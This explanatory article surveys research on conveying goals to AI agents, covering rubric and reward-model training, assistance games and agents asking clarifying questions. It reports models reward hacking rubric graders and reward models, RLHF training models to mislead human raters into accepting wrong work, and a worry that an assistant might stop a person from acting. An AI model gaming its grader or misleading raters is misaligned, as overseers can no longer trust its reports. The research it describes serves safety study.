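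HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on ratings without a rubric scored 23.9% on it, and training with the physicians' rubrics raised the score to 34.8%. Training with rubrics written by a language model gave a similar score, 35.9%, when the language model was given a reference answer, but only 32.0% when it wasn't. Expert knowledge therefore still mattered, even when a language model wrote the rubrics.

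Part of the gain may come from the choice of judge, because the small model GPT-4o-mini both supplied the reward in training and graded the medical answers in the main evaluation. On a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend much less on the grader's judgment, rubrics improved on the ratings by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### Cost, coverage and errors

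The methods ask people for different things and suit different tasks.

| Method | What people supply | Amount in the experiments | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal examples | Finished results paired with instructions | About 130,000 for 990 instructions | Goals visible in a single final state |
| Comparisons | Choices between attempts | 700 to 5,500 per robot task or game; rankings for 33,000 prompts in InstructGPT | Qualities that people recognise but cannot easily describe |
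| Rubrics | Criteria, and some judgements to check the grader | 7 to 20 criteria per question, often written by a model | Qualities that people can describe and the grader can detect |

With goal examples, people don't have to judge the agent's attempts, but a picture of the finished table doesn't show whether the robot broke a glass along the way. People comparing videos can see such accidents. Comparisons were also cheap by 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But a comparison doesn't show why someone preferred one attempt, and the reward model may learn to favour something superficial, such as the length of an answer. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better attempt is good enough.

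People can read and correct a rubric, which they cannot do with the numbers inside a reward model. A single rubric grader can also cover many tasks. But the reward doesn't reflect anything the rubric leaves out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites research in which combining scripted checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

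### Over-optimisation

All reward models make mistakes, and more training gives an agent more chances to find them. Suppose one table arrangement in 10,000 gets the top score even though the owner would hate it. If the robot tries ten random arrangements and keeps the one with the highest score, it has about a 0.1% chance of finding one of these. If it tries 100,000, it will almost certainly find one. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher predicted reward still means better work.

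*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model in place of people. A second reward model learned from the gold model's judgements, and the policy was trained to score well on the second model. The researchers could then compare the two models' scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose at first, roughly with the square root of the distance (moving four times as far brought twice the gain), and then declined.

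The distance here is the average of the log ratio that InstructGPT's training penalised. That penalty can keep a policy from moving too far, but in the 2022 experiments it did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

Leike and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The score predicted by the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed. They thought that agents exploiting the reward model in this way might be the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

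Rubric graders have the same problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias in the judge doesn't average out over many answers the way noise tends to. If the judge favours long answers, a model can raise its reward by making its answers longer without improving them.

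In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model with a weak grader and another with a strong one. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues had used. At regular intervals, the researchers had three leading models check the criteria for which each copy had newly earned credit. In medicine, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

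The weak grader often counted a requirement as met when only half of it was, as if "clean plates and forks for two" needed only the plates. It also credited points that an answer had only implied. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes about one-seventh as often.

A better grader did not correct faults in the rubric. Even after the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, so an answer gained little by leaving anything out.

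*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes rubric rewards as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. It proposes removing a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the target keeps changing. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Scores from a stronger judge rose by up to 3% on difficult medical conversations and 7% on research questions, so the method reduces the problem but does not solve it. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

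### When raters are misled

A reward model that predicted people's judgements perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. Collecting new judgements would not correct those mistakes if the owner only ever glanced at the table from the doorway.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether training increases such errors in question answering and programming. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method used for InstructGPT. The researchers compared an imperfect reward of this kind with one that depended only on whether the answer was correct or the program passed all its tests. The imperfect reward led to much larger increases in both human approval and the rate at which people accepted wrong work.

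When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the models were right more often, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, the explanations were less convincing and people often chose "unsure". The comparison suggests that the imperfect reward had trained the models to persuade people as well as to solve the task. The reward strengthens whatever leads people to approve, so this can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

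### Work too hard for the instructor to judge

Instructors can't judge some work even after inspecting it carefully. For example, an instructor who asks for a month of meals for a guest with a complicated medical diet can't tell by tasting the food whether the plan is safe.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for such tasks. People first train an agent on a simpler job that they can judge, such as checking the salt content of a recipe against food labels. That agent then helps them judge the meal plan, and they use those judgements to train a more capable agent. The new agent can help with a still harder task, and so on. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a novel, with assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how each character develops.

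Leike and colleagues assumed that evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. They noted that this can fail for a yes-or-no question, where judging the answer may be as hard as finding it. Asking for an explanation may help, but a persuasive explanation can also mislead. The helpers must also cover every aspect of the task, because an agent may sacrifice any aspect that nobody checks. Errors might also accumulate. If each of five stages preserved a correct judgement 95% of the time, and one error spoiled the result, only about 77% of correct judgements would survive all five. Leike and colleagues hoped that agents could learn to catch one another's mistakes, but left the question open.

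OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) proposed building training answers for complex tasks from the answers to simpler ones. The method assumes that people can do very small parts of a task and divide larger tasks into smaller ones. To defend a computer network, for instance, a person might ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. An AI system first learns the smallest tasks from people. People then break up slightly larger tasks, the system solves the parts, and the combined answers train it to do the larger tasks directly. Repeating this should eventually produce a system that can do the whole task unaided.

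OpenAI tried the method on five toy problems, including finding the shortest path between two points. The method did about as well as ordinary training on the correct answers, without seeing those answers. But a program stood in for the person, and the problems were easy to divide. The experiment showed that the method can work when problems are divided soundly, but left open whether people can do this for tasks such as planning a medical diet or defending a network.

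Much of the later evidence concerns debate, a related proposal in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or another model judges. The finding stated in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is encouraging for human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weaker judges. It also cites 2025 research in which debate worked best of four kinds of oversight game, though all four became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

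According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), an AI critic helped individual people find faults, but the person and critic together did no better than the critic alone. Debate helped mainly when the debaters knew something that the judge did not.

These results do not yet show which proposal would work for real agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank recursive reward modelling, debate and checking individual reasoning steps. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) also finds it unclear whether recursive reward modelling, debate or iterated amplification would work on research tasks with no clear measure of success.

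*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that an AI's advantage over people may come less from extra computing power than from facts that it has learned and people have not. Theories of debate usually treat the advantage as computing power, so that a person can check a long argument one step at a time. An owner can check the arithmetic in a meal plan this way, but not a fact about nutrition that no person has yet discovered.

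## Working out what an ambiguous instruction means

Even a grader that always agrees with the instructor about finished work does not tell the agent which result the instructor has in mind this time. "Lay the table for a guest" fits many tables, and the agent has to choose one. It can treat the instruction as evidence about a hidden goal, and use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each goal is:

P(goal | words) ∝ P(words | goal) × P(goal)

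P(goal), known as the prior, is the goal's probability before the instructor speaks. P(words | goal) is the probability that someone with that goal would use those words. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent multiplies these two probabilities for each goal, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

### Reading one instruction

Suppose a room holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the instructor says "fetch the blue one". Before the instructor speaks, each object is equally likely to be the one they want. The instructor could have said "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

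A literal reader considers only which objects fit the word. Two objects are blue, so each gets a probability of 1/2.

A pragmatic reader also considers what else the instructor could have said. Suppose the instructor chooses each word with probability proportional to the chance that a literal reader would then pick the right object. If the right object is the blue circle, a literal reader has a 1/2 chance of picking it when told "blue" and is certain to pick it when told "circle". The instructor therefore says "circle" 2/3 of the time and "blue" 1/3 of the time.

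| Object wanted | Literal reader's chance of picking it | How often the instructor uses each word |
|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 | "blue" 1/2, "square" 1/2 |
| Blue circle | "blue" 1/2, "circle" 1 | "blue" 1/3, "circle" 2/3 |
| Green square | "square" 1/2, "green" 1 | "square" 1/3, "green" 2/3 |

The instructor said "blue", which has a probability of 1/2 if the goal is the blue square, 1/3 if it is the blue circle and 0 if it is the green square. With equal priors, the probability of the blue square is

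(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5

The pragmatic reader therefore sees a 60% chance that the instruction refers to the square and a 40% chance that it refers to the circle. The same reasoning explains why "I ate some of the cookies" suggests that some are left.

A different prior can reverse the answer. If this instructor has asked for the circle three times as often as for the blue square, the blue square's weight is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 and the circle's is 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the circle is twice as likely.

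The calculation follows the Rational Speech Acts framework from cognitive science, which Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues adapted to teaching agents in *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022). A parameter, β, sets how carefully the speaker chooses words, and the example uses β = 1. At β = 3, the instructor would say "blue" for the circle only one time in nine, and the reader would be 82% sure of the square. But if the real instructor picks any true word at random, "blue" is equally likely for both objects, and the original 50/50 estimate is correct.

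### Instructions and descriptions

An instructor can tell the agent what to do ("take the white plates") or describe what matters ("chipped plates are bad"). Sumers and colleagues compared the two in a game about picking mushrooms. Each mushroom's value is the sum of the values of its features, such as being blue or spotted. An instruction names one mushroom to pick, so it helps only in patches where that mushroom grows, while a description gives the value of one feature, which applies in every patch.

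Which is more useful depends on the horizon H, the number of choices the agent will make before anyone advises it again. The average value of a piece of advice is

U = (1/H) × value now + (1 − 1/H) × value in later choices

Suppose an instruction is worth 2 for the robot's current choice and nothing for later ones, while a description is worth 1 for every choice. The instruction is better for a single choice, but over four choices it averages 0.5, compared with 1 for the description. An owner standing beside the robot should therefore give instructions, and one who is leaving for the weekend should describe what matters.

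People seem to know when to give instructions and when to give descriptions. Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants advise tourists who would visit one known patch and up to three unknown ones. Participants preferred instructions for tourists who would visit only the known patch and descriptions for the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both.

The choice between the two is evidence of how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Someone who gives an instruction is probably thinking only of the present case, so the agent should be slow to generalise from it. The researchers built a pragmatic reader that inferred this horizon along with the value of each feature. Using the participants' advice, it earned an average of 0.94 points per later choice, compared with 0.79 for a literal reader. Most of the gain came from instructions, where the literal reader learns nothing about the mushrooms it isn't told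 to pick.

The participants also departed from the theory. A speaker who cares only about the tourist's score should exaggerate, saying that spots are worth 2 points when they are worth 1, because this has a stronger influence on what the tourist chooses. The participants regularly chose the true statement instead.

### Reading a written reward as evidence

A scripted reward is also a message from a person, and an agent can interpret it in the same way. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, a designer who has only grass and dirt paths in mind writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives straight through it if it takes the reward literally.

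The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward earned in training)

The average is for an agent that follows the written reward, and β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Because there was no lava in training, the written reward is equally likely whether the true reward penalises lava or ignores it, so the robot should remain unsure about lava however clear the rest of the reward is. Similarly, the household robot can't tell from a reward written for a simulated house without laptops whether a laptop may go on the stove.

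Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose that crossing lava saves time worth 2 points, and that the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The lava's average value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward still takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. The shortcut then scores 2 − 10 = −8, so the robot goes around.

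This worked in small grid worlds, including some where the robot had no sensor reading that stood for lava. It worked less well when the written reward relied on a program that classified each square as grass, dirt or target. The robot had to find rewards that explained behaviour based on the program's labels, and also work out how uncertain those rewards were. Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The robot can only infer rewards it can represent. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that these can include rewards the designer could not have written, so a simple written reward can be evidence of a more complicated wish.

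Designers can also supply more evidence of their intent. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets them write a separate reward for each environment instead of searching for one that works in all of them. The method treats each reward as an observation of the same intent and combines them. A designer could write one reward for a kitchen with a laptop on the table and another for a kitchen with a sleeping cat.

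### Assistance games

So far the instructor has sent one message and the agent has interpreted it. In practice the two often work side by side, and everything the person does is further evidence. An assistance game is a formal model of this, in which a person and an agent share one goal that only the person knows. It consists of:

- S, the possible situations
- A_H and A_R, the actions open to the person and to the agent (R stands for "robot")
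- Θ, the possible goals
- p(s₁, θ), the probability of starting in situation s₁ with goal θ
- T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability that the two actions lead from situation s to s′
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the reward, which both players receive
- γ, a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight

The person's policy, π_H, depends on the situation and the goal. The agent's policy, π_R, depends only on what has happened so far. Together they try to maximise

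J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

where t counts the time steps and E is the average over goals and chance events. If the person's policy is fixed, finding the best policy for the agent becomes an ordinary problem of acting with incomplete information, though usually a very hard one.

The reward here depends on the goal, not on the person's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by fooling the person into accepting bad work, whereas a reward model trained on human judgements would reward it for doing so. The agent also has a reason to find out what the person wants. But to train an agent this way, designers must be able to compute the true reward for each practice goal.

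### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with about 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a particular house in a simplified version of Minecraft, and an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each empty or filled with one of nine kinds of block. The two players cannot talk, so the assistant can infer the plan only from the person's actions. The number of possible goals overstates the difficulty, since the goals are houses that people designed, and walls and roofs follow patterns.

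The reward uses the edit distance, d, which is the smallest number of blocks that the players must place or break to finish the house:

reward = d before the actions − d after them

A correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. If the assistant believes with probability p that a cell should hold brick, placing brick there earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is positive only when p is above 1/2, and otherwise the assistant does better to wait or do something else. Digging out the foundation is safe early on, because it requires little knowledge of the plan.

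Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that adjusts a policy directly from the rewards it collects. At the start, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly. The researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

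The AssistanceZero method separates predicting the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. One network produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. Before acting, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate many continuations, averaging the reward over the houses it considers possible. Training then moves the policy toward the actions this search favoured.

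The researchers needed a simulated person to train the assistant with, and tested eight. Models that maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that imitated recordings of five people was too slow, at 9%. The best one combined imitation with some planning and finished 26%. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the other simulated people.

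The table compares assistants on houses kept out of training. The "person's actions" are the blocks that the simulated person placed or broke.

| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
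| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Trained to imitate a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitating assistant practiced on 10,000 simulated sessions without a helper, then learned from only nine recorded sessions with an expert helper. More recordings might have narrowed the gap.

Sixteen people then built houses alone and with three kinds of helper, without knowing which helper was which. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

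In this game a program can measure progress because every practice house has a stored plan. Many tasks for language models have no such plan. To apply the method to them, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest collecting written task descriptions, having one model play the user, and having another judge whether the user got what the description asked for. The reward would again come from a learned grader, with the faults such graders have.

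### Goals written in words

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) adapted assistance games to language models without further training. Their assistant cannot list every possible intent, so a language model proposes a few in plain words and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. For "lay the table for a guest", the proposed intents might include a formal dinner for two and a quick lunch. The researchers avoided using the model's word probabilities as scores because typos and text length affect them.

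The assistant uses these weighted guesses to decide whether to act or ask a question. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used one language model to simulate the user and a different one as the assistant's model of the user. This makes the test more realistic, but the two models may be wrong about people in the same ways.

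It also matters when an assistant acts on its guess about what someone wants. In *MindZero* (2026), an assistant watches a person collect two blocks of particular colours and tries to help. If it waits until the goal is obvious, there is little left to do, but if it commits too early, it may guess wrong, waste time on the wrong blocks and have to change course.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives guarantees for a person and an assistant who work together repeatedly. Over T rounds, its efficient algorithms guarantee the pair about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint policy would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). The shortfall per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), to about a tenth of its initial size after 10,000 rounds. If both sides share a string of random numbers, it shrinks as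 T^(−1/2), to about a hundredth. The guarantee holds only if the person also follows an algorithm.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Every method so far relies on a model of how people choose their words or actions, and that model may be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse to take people literally when they are trying to teach, or to look for a lesson in their actions when they are not.

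Suppose a robot sees someone walking on the pavement beside a lawn and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is allowed, a person who isn't thinking about the robot takes each route half the time, while a person who wants to teach the robot always walks on the grass. Suppose also that the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. A literal robot, which assumes the person isn't thinking about it, now gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3, that the grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is teaching it, is certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if that were allowed. This certainty is unfounded if the person was only going home.

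Milli and Dragan proved that the four pairings always rank as follows in a game with a shared payoff:

teacher and pragmatic robot ≥ teacher and literal robot ≥ non-teacher and literal robot ≥ non-teacher and pragmatic robot

The proof ranks the four pairings of person and robot in three steps. First, a teacher does at least as well with a pragmatic robot as with a literal one, because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best partner for a teacher. Second, a teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher does. Third, a non-teacher does at least as well with a literal robot as with a pragmatic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for a non-teacher. The pragmatic robot therefore has both the best and the worst result of the four pairings, and which robot is the better choice depends on how often people teach.

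Milli and Dragan used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles, some of whom knew that a learner would watch. Even for people who were trying to teach, the literal robot identified the dangerous colours more accurately than the pragmatic robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the model of a teacher better than that of a non-teacher. But simulating such a mixture lowered the pragmatic robot's accuracy only to 90%, which was not enough to explain the result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

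Milli and Dragan proved that one model can predict people's behaviour better than another and still infer their goals worse. The better predictor may be more accurate about details that are the same whatever the person wants, such as how fast they walk, but less accurate about the few choices that distinguish one goal from another.

One reply is to infer how the person is communicating instead of assuming it. In the mushroom experiment, the reader that inferred the horizon earned 0.94 points per choice, while readers that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91. The reader that inferred the horizon also did slightly better than one given the true horizon, because people didn't follow the theory exactly.

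Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can be impossible to correct. A person and a robot take turns stacking blocks, and two blocks are already in place. Shape A now needs a block at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted B would have done that half the time, so if the robot's prior for A was b, its new probability is

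b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b was 0.25, this is only 0.4, and the robot finishes B. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person has no move that would stop the robot from finishing B. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, which even a literal robot would have understood, so it takes the block at the side to mean A.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that one move is enough when each goal can have its own action to signal it, and they argue that this gives people more control even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But a person who wants B and isn't trying to signal anything will place the block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build A, a mistake that Milli and Dragan warned about. Which robot is safer depends on whether users know that the pragmatic robot reads their moves as signals. The new method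 has so far been tested only in simulation.

### Preferences and irrationality

Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour does not reveal what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and includes all their biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

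Suppose an owner leaves dirty plates in the sink every night. The owner may want them there, may hate it but always do the opposite of what he or she wants, or may have no preference and leave them out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour but call for different help. In general, every reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. So whatever the agent does, it cannot rule out a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose.

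Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The three explanations of the dirty plates are about as short as possible, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation, such as that the owner likes a clean kitchen but is tired after dinner, must also describe human weaknesses, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it. They did prove that any explanation stays about equally simple when both its parts are reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and plans against their own wishes.

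Observing the person more can't help, because the proof already assumes that the agent knows the person's whole policy. The agent needs assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They see "no reason for despair", because people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. A modest assumption might be enough for an agent to infer the rest from data.

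The Minecraft experiment shows one way to supply an assumption about how people pursue goals. The researchers gave each player a house to build, so they knew the goal and could observe how people pursue it, mistakes included. To apply their findings to someone's kitchen, they would have to assume that people pursue their own goals much as they pursue assigned ones. Relying on instructions also requires an assumption, that people mostly ask for what they want.

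### When the person's model of the agent is wrong

An instructor also has to guess what the agent already knows. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied this with a robot that learns to set a table from pairs of arrangements, one better than the other. A person makes up both arrangements, whereas usually the robot chooses the pairs and the person says which is better.

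A person who knows the answer can choose more informative pairs than the robot can. If eight table settings are still possible, the robot's best question rules out four of them, which is one bit of information. A well-chosen pair from the teacher might rule out six, which is two bits. In simulations, teaching took about half as many rounds as having the robot ask questions.

This advantage depends on the teacher knowing what the robot has already learned. If one family member explains the cutlery and another later explains the mugs, the first may then waste time explaining the mugs again. Four simulated teachers who took turns without seeing one another's lessons needed about 1.1 rounds for each number the robot had to learn, compared with 0.8 for fully informed teachers.

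Mirenzi and Admoni therefore had the robot show each teacher a pair of arrangements that represented something it had learned. The robot chose the pair that would best correct what the teacher was likely to believe about it, which brought the figure down to about 0.95. Showing a summary of the robot's beliefs helped only on the smallest problems.

They also tested this with 101 people, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup. Each person took turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The corrective pairs improved what the robot had learned by the end, compared with no information and with the simple summary, but the effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). The robot did not make significantly more progress during participants' own turns with the corrective pairs than with the summary. It chose the pairs by assuming that teachers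 update their beliefs as it does, so it also relied on a model of the person that could be wrong.

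## Teaching during use: questions, corrections and advice

An agent that can't tell what its instructor wants may be able to ask. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how likely the agent's best guess is to be wrong and what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent is 60% sure that "the blue one" means the square, and that fetching the right object is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

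0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

An answer that settles the matter guarantees 10, so the question is worth up to 6. If the agent is 95% sure, acting at once is worth 9.25 and the question at most 0.75, which may be less than the cost of bothering the owner. In general, if p is the probability that the best guess is right, a question is worth at most

(1 − p) × (value if right − value if wrong)

The value of a question depends as much on the harm a mistake would do as on how unsure the robot is. If fetching the wrong object would break an heirloom, a loss of 100, a question is worth 5.5 even when the robot is 95% sure.

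Instructors also give wrong or unclear answers. If answers are right only 80% of the time, an agent that starts at 60/40 and follows the answer averages 7, so the question is worth 3. A question has value only if some answer could change what the agent does. At 95/5, with the original stakes, the question is worth nothing, because the agent should still think the square is 83% likely even after hearing "the circle", so no answer would change its choice.

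### How often agents ask

These calculations assume that the agent knows how unsure it is. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents notice gaps in their instructions. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder, with six incomplete versions of each. Each incomplete version left the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles what a model sees and runs its tools). Including the complete versions, there were 20,160 runs.

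Agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses, and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated how much answers would have helped. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task.

| What was unclear | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Did both, if someone had answered (estimate) |
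|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents rarely asked about constraints they hadn't been given. An agent that doesn't know its goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish the job without knowing a constraint. The zero in the last row is a harsh score, because nobody had told those agents the rules they broke. The row above is fairer, because the instructions mentioned restrictions but left their scope open. Agents there finished 72% of the tasks but obeyed the restrictions in only 47%.

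The estimates assume that the user's answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start. An answer that comes late may help less. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this by inserting the missing information at fixed points in the work, whether or not the agent had asked. On MCP-Atlas, a collection of short tasks that involve choosing the right tools, agents that knew the goal from the start succeeded in at least one of three attempts 80% of the time. The rate was 78% when they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, and 39% at seven tenths, which was no better than when they never learned it (40%). Information about inputs, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly.

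In the paper's results on software repairs, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no clarification. Perhaps code is easier to revise than a chain of tool calls. Each figure rests on about 20 pairs of model and task, so both are rough.

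Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could ask a simulated user questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%, too late to be much use if the goal was unclear. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%, so asking more often did not by itself lead to success. Newer models have replaced all three, but the more recent models in *AM-Bench* also seldom asked questions.

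### Training agents to ask

Telling a model to ask when in doubt does not solve the problem. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their training method, CIGAsk, therefore uses two rewards. One is for the content of the question. A separate, frozen model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is

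log P(correct answer | reply) − log P(correct answer | no reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or 1.39. If the reply leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is 0. The other reward is positive if the model was right to ask at that point and negative if it was not, according to a label that marks each request as ambiguous or clear. The method therefore needs practice requests with known answers and known ambiguities, which designers can write more easily for factual questions than for laying a table.

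A useful question must also be one the user can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains agents to question a simulated user before they start writing software, and rewards them based on how much the information affects success and whether users are likely to know it. A robot's owner can say who is coming to dinner, but probably not how tightly the robot should grip a wine glass. *LHAW* (2026), from which Gulati and colleagues drew their tasks, measures the improvement per question and varies how much the agent believes a question burdens the user. An agent may finish more tasks by asking questions but still annoy its user if it needs ten questions to gain what another agent gains from one.

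### Learning a new task from explanation

A question can also start a lesson. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) described Instructo-Soar, a simulated robot that learned tasks through typed conversation. When the instructor told it to push the green button, it replied that this was new and asked how. The instructor told it to move to the grey table, then above the button, then down. One of these steps was also new, so the robot asked about it, and the instructor explained it before going on. The instructor could therefore divide a task up in any way. Huffman calculated that a procedure of six basic actions could be taught in more than 100 ways, and one of seven in more than 400.

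Instructo-Soar asked when it reached an impasse, a point where its knowledge was not enough to choose or carry out the next action. Its questions therefore became rarer as it learned. It also tried to explain to itself why each instruction worked, so that one example would be enough. Suppose the instructor wants an office door blocked open and tells the robot to pick up a red block and drop it beside the door. A robot that memorised this would look for a red block every time. If it knows that heavy objects resist sliding, it can work out that the colour is irrelevant and the weight is not. The resulting rule is roughly:

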